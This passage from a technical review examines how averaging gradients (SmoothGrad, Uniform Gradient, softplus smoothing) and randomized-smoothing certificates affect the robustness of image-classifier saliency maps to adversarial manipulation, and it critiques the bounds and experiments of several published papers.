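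The learning rate may also have affected the 2020 comparison. IG-NORM used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size, and the paper doesn't give the learning rates for SSR or adversarial training. If changing the learning rate alone can reduce an average angle from 36 degrees to 6, a gap of three degrees between two penalties could easily come from differences in training settings. A new test of SSR would need a separately tuned learning rate for every method, including ordinary training.

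## How does averaging gradients at inference steady the map?

Averaging at inference changes only how a program computes the map, so it can be used on a network that can't be retrained, unlike a training penalty. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017) to make heatmaps easier to read, a few months before Ghorbani and colleagues published their attacks. Saliency maps of photographs often look like scattered dots, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that many of the dots came from meaningless fluctuations in the gradient.

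They illustrated this by tracking one pixel's derivatives along the straight line between a photograph and a copy with added noise (standard deviation 0.01). A person could not tell the two images apart, and the network classified every image on the line correctly. Yet the derivatives changed substantially, even compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient. If the gradient at one point is this erratic, an average over nearby points should be more informative.

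### The two recipes

SmoothGrad takes an image $x$ and its predicted class, and then works as follows:

1. The program makes $n$ copies of the image and adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. It computes the gradient of the original class's logit at each noisy copy, even if the network would now predict another class.
3. It averages the $n$ gradients, pixel by pixel.

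$$SG(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They tested this on a network called Inception v3 and judged the maps by eye, because they had no agreed way to score them. The improvement was greatest for objects on a plain background. They also found that adding noise during training cleaned up the maps, and that combining this with averaging at inference worked best. They suggested penalising large derivatives during training as a more direct way to get cleaner maps.

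Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative, Uniform Gradient, based on a technique that smooths 3D surfaces by replacing each point with an average of its neighbours. Uniform Gradient follows the same three steps but draws the noise uniformly from within a radius $r$ of the image. Their definition does not specify whether $r$ limits the change in each pixel value or the Euclidean length of the noise. They give $r$ on the pixel scale, which suggests that each value moves by at most $r$ in either direction.

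Noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. If an image's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ puts about 16 per cent of them below 0 or above 1, where the network has had no training examples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps to these values, with a share as high as 12.6 per cent in its experiment. Clipping the noisy copies back into range would avoid the problem, but the average would no longer have the exact meaning described next.

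### The gradient of a blurred model

Averaging over noise can be applied to the model's output instead of its gradient. With $q$ as the density of the noise, define the blurred model

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\, f(x + \varepsilon) = \int f(x + \varepsilon)\, q(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

The blur runs across neighbouring images in the space of all possible images, so the picture itself doesn't get blurry. Differentiating under the integral gives

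$$\nabla \tilde f(x) = \int \nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\, q(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\, \nabla f(x + \varepsilon)$$

The left-hand side is the ordinary saliency map of $\tilde f$, and the right-hand side is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples. We can swap the derivative and the integral even for a ReLU network, because the noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink and the network's finite Lipschitz constant bounds every ratio of output change to input change. Wang and colleagues state the Gaussian case as their Proposition 1, and the same argument applies to uniform noise.

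For Gaussian noise there is a second form, which needs no gradients at all. Writing $z = x + \varepsilon$ moves the dependence on $x$ from the model to the density $q(z - x)$, whose derivative with respect to $x$ is $q(z-x)\,(z - x)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\nabla \tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\varepsilon\, f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high when noise raises that pixel and low when noise lowers it. The score is even easier to interpret when the noise on each pixel is uniform, because integrating a derivative over an interval leaves only the values at its ends. The score for pixel $i$ is then the model's output with that pixel raised by $r$, minus its output with the pixel lowered by $r$, divided by $2r$ and averaged over noise on the other pixels. Uniform Gradient therefore measures the effect of a change of a definite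 size, rather than the infinitesimal change used in a saliency map.

The identity holds only for signed gradients. Some programs take absolute values before averaging, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's derivative is +1 on half of the noisy copies and −1 on the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, avoids this problem.

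The identity also shows that an averaged map describes $\tilde f$, while the network's predictions still come from $f$. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with methods that explain a smooth surrogate for the network, so the map may not be faithful to the network itself.

### One ReLU unit

The simplest case is a network with one input and one unit, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$. Its gradient is 0 at −0.01 and 1 at +0.01. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of $x$, which gives the share of copies that land above zero. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this share is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For uniform noise on $[-r, r]$, it is $(x + r)/(2r)$ when $|x| \le r$.

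| Map | At −0.01 | At +0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Uniform Gradient, r = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Averaging replaces the jump with a ramp about as wide as the noise. The ramp is slightly steeper for uniform noise here only because a radius of 0.1 gives less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.058. A radius of 0.173 would raise the standard deviation to 0.1 and reduce the difference to 0.058, making Uniform Gradient the steadier of the two.

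The same thing happens in the earlier two-pixel network, whose output is the larger of its two pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the SmoothGrad map is (0.503, 0.497) at the first image and (0.497, 0.503) at the second. The map turns by about 0.6 degrees between the two images, while the saliency map turns by 90 degrees. The averaged map divides the importance almost equally between the pixels, although the network's output at each image depends on only one of them.

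Averaging can also make a map less steady. At inputs of 0.05 and 0.07, the single ReLU has the same gradient, 1, because both points lie on the same straight piece. SmoothGrad gives 0.69 and 0.76 because some of the noisy copies fall on the other side of the kink, and their share changes as the input moves. Averaging cannot raise the gradient's worst rate of change over the whole space, but an image in a large linear region may lose some stability.

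### Softplus smoothing without retraining

Dombrowski and colleagues got a similar effect with one gradient computation. They take the prediction from the original ReLU network and the map from a copy with the same weights but softplus units. They call this β-smoothing and found that a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well. Attackers make the same substitution, but with a much sharper bend so that the copy closely follows the original network. The defender uses a wider bend to smooth out the network's small kinks.

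For a single unit, softplus smoothing is exactly equivalent to averaging over noise. The derivative of $\text{softplus}_\beta(z)$ is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, which is also the probability that a random number from a logistic distribution with scale $1/\beta$ falls below $z$. The softplus gradient therefore equals the average ReLU gradient under logistic noise. The logistic distribution looks much like a Gaussian, and Dombrowski and colleagues match $\beta$ to a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$. A noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$ then corresponds to $\beta \approx 17$. With that $\beta$, the two gradients in the single-ReLU example differ by 0.09, close to the 0.08 difference with SmoothGrad.

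When the input has many pixels, the logistic noise acts along the unit's weight vector $w$, and the matching sharpness becomes $\beta/\|w\|$. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks because noise added to the pixels reaches every later unit in a correlated way, whereas softplus rounds each unit separately. For deep networks, Dombrowski and colleagues observed only that the two methods produced visually similar maps, both much less noisy than the plain gradient.

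The right $\beta$ varies between networks. Softplus copies used to attack DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with many layers, had to start at $\beta = 30$ instead of 10, because at lower values the copy's map no longer resembled the original network's. A small $\beta$ can also ruin the copy's accuracy, as happened to the trained ResNet-50 in tests by Mehrpanah and colleagues. A defender who uses the copy only for maps would see no drop in accuracy, because the original network still makes the predictions, and could be explaining a copy that no longer classifies.

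Dombrowski and colleagues first tested whether smoothing could undo an attack. They took images that an attacker had altered to produce a chosen target map and lowered $\beta$ step by step. The maps for all six attribution methods became less like the target and more like the original. Raising $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad had the same effect. They then attacked the smoothed maps directly, running 100 targeted attacks on the gradient and 100 on layer-wise relevance propagation. The manipulated maps matched their targets less closely than without smoothing, and the changes to the images were at least as visible. SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing gave comparable protection.

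However, the attacks on softplus maps were shorter. They ran for 500 steps or fewer on most of the six methods, while most of the attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500. A smoother map is easier to differentiate and may take fewer steps to attack, but using the same number of steps for both would make a better comparison.

The main advantage of softplus smoothing is that it takes little computation. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as a plain saliency map, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. *Semantic Pullbacks*, a method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), also uses a formula to soften the on-off decisions inside a network and so avoid repeated noisy passes. It can be combined with noise averaging.

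### How many noisy copies?

The blurring identity describes an average over infinitely many noise samples, but a program uses a few dozen. In a ReLU network, the gradient averaged over a fixed set of 50 noise patterns still jumps whenever one of the noisy copies crosses a kink, but each jump is one-fiftieth the size of the jump in that copy's own gradient.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, worked out how quickly the average settles. If no gradient is longer than $G$, they show that

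$$n \ge C \left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

samples bring the sampled map within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The logarithm grows slowly. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from 11 inputs to the 150,528 of a colour photograph raises the requirement less than threefold. The printed proof loses a factor of $d$ along the way, but the result survives, because the variance of an average of independent vectors already falls as $1/n$ in any number of dimensions. The typical error is at most $G/\sqrt{n}$, or about 14 per cent of $G$ for 50 samples.

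That error can be large compared with the averaged map when the gradients at the noisy copies point in many directions, because they mostly cancel and leave a short average. If the true average is a third as long as a typical single gradient, two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered image, each made with its own 50 random noise patterns, would have a cosine distance of about 0.14. Someone testing an attack could easily mistake this difference for damage. Using the same noise patterns for both maps removes most of the problem.

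Agarwal and colleagues also connect SmoothGrad to a different kind of explanation. LIME is a method that queries a model at many points around an input and fits a simple model to the answers. They define a version for continuous inputs, C-LIME, which fits a linear function to the outputs at points drawn from Gaussian noise. The best-fitting slopes are

$$\Sigma^{-1}\, \text{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$$

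where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. For $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ this is the gradient-free form of the blurred gradient given earlier, so C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree when both have unlimited samples. A SmoothGrad map is therefore the best straight-line summary of the network over the whole cloud of noisy images. With few samples they differ greatly in practice. Each gradient supplies a number for every pixel, while each output is only one number, and an ordinary linear fit to a 224-by-224 colour image would need more than 150,000 outputs.

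Agarwal and colleagues experimented on small tables of data instead of images. One had two simulated features, one had 15 financial measures for predicting bankruptcy, and one had 11 features of online shopping visits. The networks had 10 units in each hidden layer. C-LIME and SmoothGrad gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 samples. To test stability, they compared each input's explanation with those at ten random neighbours and took the largest difference, which was close to zero for SmoothGrad with 200 samples. Because the neighbours were random, this tests stability only against noise.

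They also prove a stability result that gives the averaged map a Lipschitz constant of $G/2\sigma$, with no term for the number of pixels. This constant is too small because one step of the proof drops a factor of 2. For $f(x) = |x|$, the gradient's length is at most 1, so $G = 1$, but the SmoothGrad map changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero, above the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. Restoring the factor gives $G/\sigma$, and a tighter calculation gives $0.8\,G/\sigma$, which this example attains exactly.

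### Testing Theorem 2 at the size of a photograph

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues uses a limit on the output instead of the gradient. If $|f|$ never exceeds $F$, they show that the SmoothGrad map has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2F/\sigma^2$. Differentiating the density a second time gives the Hessian of the blurred model:

$$\tilde H(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\big(\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top - \sigma^2 I\big)\, f(x + \varepsilon)\Big]$$

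The curvature in any direction $u$ of length one then satisfies

$$|u^\top \tilde H u| \le \frac{F}{\sigma^4}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(u \cdot \varepsilon)^2 + \sigma^2\big] = \frac{F}{\sigma^4}\,(\sigma^2 + \sigma^2) = \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}$$

The theorem doesn't require the network to be smooth, so it covers ReLU networks, to which the curvature bounds on the raw gradient do not apply. Calculating the expectation exactly instead of splitting it into two terms lowers the constant from 2 to 0.97. The limit $F$ must hold for every input, including those far outside the pixel range, because Gaussian noise can produce any of them. A softmax probability meets this condition with $F = 1$, but the logits of a ReLU network generally don't, because they can grow without limit.

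For a softmax probability and $\sigma = 0.2$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the constant is $2/0.04 = 50$. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 on a 224-by-224 colour image corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 12.2, so the theorem limits the change in the map to $50 \times 12.2$, or about 600.

Such a change is impossible. The gradient-free form of the average also limits the length of the map:

$$\|\nabla \tilde f(x)\| \le \frac{F}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon|u \cdot \varepsilon| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{F}{\sigma} \approx \frac{0.8\,F}{\sigma}$$

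where $u$ is the direction of the map. That comes to 4 for these settings, and two vectors of length 4 can differ by at most 8. The theorem's allowance is about 75 times larger than this ceiling. It improves on the ceiling only for steps shorter than 0.16, and changing every pixel value by a single brightness level already moves the image 1.5. The corrected bound of Agarwal and colleagues improves on its own ceiling of $2G$ only for steps shorter than 0.5.

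The noise is too small in the attacker's direction to hide the attack. It moves the image a typical distance of 78, more than six times as far as the attack does, but it spreads that distance over 150,528 dimensions. In any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the attacker's step is 61 times longer than that. The noisy copies of the original image therefore hardly overlap with those of the altered image, so the two averages come from almost entirely separate sets of images. In the worst case, the network could behave quite differently on each set. Real networks are unlikely to do so, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

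Wang and colleagues use the theorem to work out when SmoothGrad should be more robust than a saliency map. Their condition for a ball of radius $\delta$ is $\sigma > \sqrt{\delta F/L}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the output within the ball. At $\delta = 12.2$, $F = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the condition holds only if $L$ is above about 300. Even then, it shows only that SmoothGrad has a lower upper limit than the saliency map, and SmoothGrad may still be less steady.

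*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, a follow-up by Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), gives a bound with $1/\sigma$ in place of $1/\sigma^2$. The bound covers only one-layer ReLU networks and compares the map at an image with the map at the nearest image that the network assigns to another class. In the single-ReLU example, the steepest slope is also proportional to $1/\sigma$, at $0.4/\sigma$. Later researchers have looked for proofs that cover every perturbation within a useful budget, and these proofs generally start from a modified average.

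### The 2020 tests

Averaging has no useful guarantee, so the case for it depends on experiments. In 2020, Wang and colleagues attacked four kinds of map on networks with ordinary training. They used a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and the flower photographs, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Both averaged maps used 50 samples, and the program multiplied gradients by pixel values to make the final map. The table gives the cosine-distance areas for the top-k attack (lower is better).

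| Attribution map | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | Flowers (64 × 64) | ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

On ImageNet, averaging gradients reduced the mean angle between the original and attacked maps from about 46 degrees for the saliency map to 33 for SmoothGrad and 30 for Uniform Gradient. Both averaged maps also scored better than Integrated Gradients on all four measures, and scores were almost the same under the manipulate attack.

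On CIFAR-10, averaging hardly helped. Uniform Gradient improved the average angle by only about one degree, and Integrated Gradients did slightly better than either averaged map. SmoothGrad's pixel ranking was less stable than the plain saliency map's, with a Spearman area of 1.67 compared with 1.85.

Wang and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad suits small images and Uniform Gradient suits large ones, and they suggest further research on the role of image size. But they also used more noise on ImageNet than on the two smaller datasets, because it made the ImageNet maps look better. SmoothGrad's standard deviation was 20 per cent of each image's pixel range on ImageNet and 10 per cent on the smaller datasets. Uniform Gradient's radius was about 51 out of 255 on ImageNet and only 4 on the smaller datasets.

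If the radius applies to each pixel value, Uniform Gradient's noise had a standard deviation of about 2.3 brightness levels on the smaller images, roughly a tenth of SmoothGrad's 25. An attack could change a pixel by up to 8 levels, enough to move it outside the range that Uniform Gradient's noise covered. On ImageNet the two methods were much closer, at about 29 levels for Uniform Gradient and 51 for SmoothGrad. The amount of noise could therefore explain why Uniform Gradient did so little on small images and so much on large ones. The flower results fit this explanation. On the same images and network, SmoothGrad, with far more noise, cut the area from 0.53 to 0.28, while Uniform Gradient only cut it to 0.50. Testing each method at several noise levels on each dataset would separate the effects of image size and noise.

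More noise does not always improve the map. When Wang and colleagues varied Uniform Gradient's radius from 2 to 64 on a single image, small values left the speckle in place and large ones made the map too dark. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows that, in a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, each noise level picks out a different band of fine or coarse detail. Changing $\sigma$ can therefore produce contradictory maps of the same image. If a user tries several settings and keeps the most convincing map, that map may reflect the user's expectations more than the network's behaviour.

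### Attacks transferred from the saliency map

Wang and colleagues also tested how well attacks on the saliency map transfer to the averaged maps. They ran the mass-centre attack against the saliency map of the ordinary ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, then computed all four maps for the altered images. The scores are areas over the usual four budgets.

| Attribution map | Cosine distance (lower is better) | Spearman correlation (higher is better) | Mass-centre displacement (lower is better) |
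|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (the target) | 1.01 | 1.73 | 24.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 1.87 | 17.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 2.12 | 9.0 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.41 | 2.17 | 5.1 |

Integrated Gradients offered little protection, but both averaged maps changed much less. The attack moved the saliency map's centre almost five times as far as Uniform Gradient's. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that smoother geometry makes attacks less likely to transfer. That makes sense, because the attacker tunes the perturbation to the kinks around one image, and the averaged map depends on copies of the image that are far from it.

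The direct top-k attacks on the averaged maps gave almost the same cosine areas, 0.49 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Uniform Gradient. The searches may have been weak, but sampling error could also produce this pattern. If the program drew fresh noise for every map, the original and attacked maps would differ even without an attack, and every attack that did little further damage would get about the same score. If the average were a third as long as a typical gradient, sampling alone would give Uniform Gradient a cosine distance of about 0.14 at each budget, which adds up to an area of about 0.41. In that case, averaging would have resisted the attacks better than the scores suggest. Computing two maps of each unaltered image with separate noise would show how much of the measured change came from the attack.

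## Can smoothing guarantee that a map will hold?

Proving that a map is safe takes a certificate rather than a failed attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the map by more than a stated amount. Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues is a certificate of this kind, but for a photograph its bound is larger than any change a map can undergo. Other researchers have tried to get tighter guarantees by changing what they average, and most adapt a proof first used to certify class predictions.

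That proof comes from randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Suppose the network assigns a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies to one class. If an attacker moves the image a Euclidean distance $\rho$, the distribution of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps the old one. The share therefore can't fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \rho/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. A class with 90 per cent of the copies keeps at least 61 per cent after a step of length $\sigma$, and it keeps its majority until the step reaches $1.28\,\sigma$. The proof uses only the classes the network returns, so kinks in the network's function don't matter. But it covers only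 the most common class among the noisy copies, and the network's answer for the image without noise can still change.

### Keeping the top pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, showed that the same argument works for any quantity between 0 and 1, including a pixel's score in a rescaled map. They take the absolute values of the gradient, divide by the largest, and average over noisy copies. Let $h_i$ be the average score of pixel $i$. An attack can lower one pixel's score and raise another's at the same time, so pixel $i$ is certain to stay ahead of pixel $j$ only if

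$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_j$$

A comparison of two pixels can then give a guarantee for the whole top-$K$ set. For example, if $K = 100$ and the 70th-ranked pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 130th, at least 70 of the original top 100 pixels must stay in the top 100. If fewer stayed, at least 31 pixels would have to enter from outside, and at least one of them would come from rank 131 or lower. All of the original top 70 would still be ahead of that pixel, so they would be in the top 100 too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 70 stayed.

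This theorem guarantees almost nothing for plain SmoothGrad. With 50 noisy copies of a 224-by-224 colour image, the sampling error on each score could be as large as 0.395 at 95 per cent confidence. Two pixels would need scores at least 0.79 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the proof to separate them. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which cut the error to 0.031, but the guarantees were still vacuous. The scale is probably the cause, because a few very large gradient entries push almost all the other scores close to zero, where the gaps between them are too small.

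Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, converts the scores in each noisy copy's map before averaging, giving the highest-scoring fraction $\tau$ of pixels a 1 and the rest a 0. A pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it reached the top group. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a budget of 0.03 and 8,192 copies, a pixel with an average of 70 per cent is certain to stay ahead of every pixel with 52 per cent or less. Another of their theorems implies that, with the same settings, a pixel in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the copies will stay in the top 31 per cent.

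They computed certificates for 64 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the top 20 per cent of pixels as the set to protect. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful guarantees. A version that averages squared gradients instead never had a certified overlap above 0.00023, which is effectively zero. Clipping only the largest 1 per cent of scores, and keeping graded scores below that, worked almost as well as full sparsification. That fits the explanation that a few extreme values spoil the scale. (Two unrelated maps would share about 20 per cent of their top pixels by chance, so a certified overlap below 0.2 is of little use.)

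A map with a weak certificate can still hold up under attack. When Levine and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images, the clipped version was much steadier than SmoothGrad and about as steady as averaged squared gradients, whose ImageNet certificates were close to zero. They computed the attacks on a separately trained softplus network, so a direct attack might have shown a difference between the clipped version and averaged squared gradients.

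### The overlap of two noise balls

A top-$K$ guarantee doesn't cover the size of the scores or the order of the remaining pixels. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) tried to certify the whole map using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two maps. (This is not the Wang of Wang and colleagues.) They average the maps of noisy images drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the original.

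When an attacker moves the image, the ball moves too. Noisy images that lie in both balls contribute equally to both averages, so only images outside the overlap can change the map. Let $M$ be the greatest possible length of the unsmoothed map, $V_S$ the volume of one ball, and $V_U$ the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls. The averaged map $h$ can then change by a length of at most $a = M V_U / V_S$. From this, Wang and Kong derive

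$$\cos\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \ge T = \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + M^2 V_U^2 / V_S^2}}$$

If the balls don't overlap, $V_U/V_S$ is 2. With $\|h(x)\|$ equal to $M$, its largest possible value, the formula gives $T = 1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. That can't be right as a guarantee, because the two averages come from separate sets of images, so one map could be the exact reverse of the other, with a cosine of −1.

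The error is in the last step of the proof, which assumes that the most harmful change is perpendicular to the original map. A change that also points partly backwards does more damage. For a map of length 1 and a change of length 0.6, the perpendicular change leaves a cosine of 0.86, but the worst change leaves 0.80. A change longer than the map can reverse it completely. The correct bound is

$$\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h(x)\|^2} \quad \text{when } a < \|h(x)\|$$

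and there is no useful guarantee for larger $a$. A stated value of 0.9 therefore becomes 0.87, 0.8 becomes 0.66, and anything below 0.71 becomes no guarantee.

The table shows results that Wang and Kong report for averaged Integrated Gradients maps on networks with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Stated bound on cosine, r = 3.5, budget 0.5 | Stated radius needed for a cosine of 0.9, budget 0.5 | Same, budget 1.0 |
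|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.51 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | not given | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 74.6 | 149.3 |

The highest cosine bound they list for any digit or ImageNet network at a fixed radius and budget is 0.64, so none of these bounds holds after the correction. The radii could still support a cosine of 0.87, but only if $M$ is right. Wang and Kong call Integrated Gradients well bounded because its scores add up to the change in the output, but a limit on the sum doesn't limit the length of the score vector. For example, scores of 5 and −4.5 add up to 0.5 but have a length of 6.7.

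They also attacked 200,000 digit images at each setting and found no violation of the stated bound. This can't repair the proof, but it is some evidence that the maps are steady in practice. The evidence is limited because the attack targeted the top pixels instead of the angle.

Even with the proof corrected, the guarantee covers only very small attacks on large images. In the 150,528 dimensions of a colour photograph, two balls of radius $r$ share little of their volume if their centres are even slightly apart. Even in the best case, the corrected guarantee disappears when the attack budget exceeds about $1.35\,r/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With $r = 3.5$, that limit is 0.17 for a 28-by-28 digit and 0.012 for the photograph.

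Wang and Kong also tested center smoothing, an existing certificate for networks with complex outputs, on digit images. As the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.5, its upper limit on cosine distance rose from 1.21 to 2.00, the largest distance possible. These limits may be closer to what averaging can guarantee, though Wang and Kong dismissed them as too loose to be useful.

Adding averaging to a training penalty doesn't always make a map steadier. In direct attacks on CIFAR-10, uniform averaging with a radius of 0.5 slightly helped a network with ordinary training, raising top-k intersection from 0.34 to 0.39 for saliency maps and from 0.47 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. For a network trained with IG-NORM, the same averaging lowered the scores from 0.66 to 0.63 and from 0.71 to 0.67, respectively.

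### A vote for every pixel

A map can have a high certified overlap without showing which pixels are safe. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify each pixel separately by treating the map as a segmentation, a task in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Their procedure for one image is:

1. The program makes 100 noisy copies and computes an attribution map for each.
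2. In each map, it marks the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the others as unimportant.
3. It counts the votes for each pixel across the 100 maps.
4. If the votes show that a pixel's true share for one label is above a threshold $\tau$, the program certifies that label. Otherwise it abstains and colours the pixel grey.

A certified label holds for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

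The standard settings are $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, which give a radius of 0.10. Because 100 copies are only a sample, a single pixel would need about 89 votes, rather than 75, at the chosen confidence of 99.9 per cent. A simple correction for testing all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image at once would raise this to 96.

Anani and colleagues found that no method could certify any pixels at $\tau = 0.95$, and the small sample of 100 votes is enough to explain this. A pixel whose true share was exactly 95 per cent would still win all 100 votes about 0.6 per cent of the time, more often than the permitted error of 0.1 per cent. Certifying a pixel at this threshold would take at least 135 votes, all of them unanimous.

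The tests covered 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Two of the methods had no version for the transformer. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified all the images with high confidence, so the results may be better than for typical photographs.

For maps computed at the input pixels of ResNet-18, the certified share was close to zero for saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and most other gradient-based methods. The vote resembles Sparsified SmoothGrad, so averaging did little to help these maps pass the pixel-level test. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records how the output changes, were the steadiest methods. On the transformer, gradient-based maps did about as poorly, while RISE still had a high certified share.

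Certified shares were generally higher for maps computed at a network's last spatial layer and enlarged to the size of the image. But saliency maps computed this way on the convolutional networks had high shares because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image, which made them useless as explanations. When Anani and colleagues joined four photographs into a grid and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the right one, these maps did no better than chance. Layer-wise relevance propagation, RISE and a related method that slides a mask over the image located the right photograph almost perfectly at $K = 10$.

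The total certified share can also be high because most pixels are easy to certify as unimportant. With $K = 5$, even a random ranking would leave each pixel outside the top group in about 95 per cent of the copies, close to the number of votes required. The share of pixels certified as important is therefore more useful at small $K$.

### How the certificates compare with real attacks

The table compares the three certificates at ImageNet scale. The attack in the third row changes every pixel value by up to 8/255, a Euclidean distance of up to 12.2. The comparison assumes that Anani and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1.

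| | Levine and colleagues | Wang and Kong | Anani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | How many top pixels stay in the top 20% | The direction of the whole map | Whether each pixel stays in or out of the top K% |
| Euclidean budget | 0.03 | 0.5 to 2 (with the flawed proof) | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Attack distance divided by budget | 407 | 6 to 24 | 55 to 122 |
| Noisy copies | 8,192 | 100,000 | 100 |
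| Confidence | 95% | 99%, with an error of about 0.001 in the bound | 99.9% |

A budget of 0.10 lets an attacker change one colour value by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or every value in the photograph by less than a tenth of a level. The two certificates with sound proofs therefore cover changes to a few values or extremely faint changes to all of them, but not the attacks researchers normally use to test maps.

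More samples would help only a little. With $\sigma = 0.15$, even 100,000 unanimous votes for a pixel would extend its certified radius to only about 0.57. A radius of 12.2 at $\tau = 0.75$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 18 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would completely hide the picture.

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended top-$k$ certificates to other kinds of budget, including the per-pixel limit that most attackers use. They restrict how much a perturbation can change a map with the mathematics of differential privacy, which restricts how much one person's record can change a published statistic. They report that their top-$k$ pixels were twice as robust as those from earlier methods when computation was very limited. Wang and Kong note that per-pixel smoothing certificates for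 class predictions shrink as images get larger, so changing the type of budget is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

The compute needed to certify a map depends on the attribution method as well as the number of copies. With 100 copies, a saliency map takes 100 forward and backward passes, while RISE, which used 6,000 masks per map, takes 600,000 forward passes. Wang and Kong report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. Processing their default of 100,000 copies in that time would require more than 6,000 Integrated Gradients maps a second, each of which needs many gradients, so the figure probably comes from a much smaller sample.

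All three certificates cover only the smoothed map, so a user who certifies a Sparsified SmoothGrad map but displays the ordinary saliency map has no guarantee for the one displayed. Levine and colleagues' guarantee also compares the sampled map of the original image with an average over infinitely many copies of the altered one, so someone who samples both maps has to allow for additional error in the second.

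### Certificates since mid-2025

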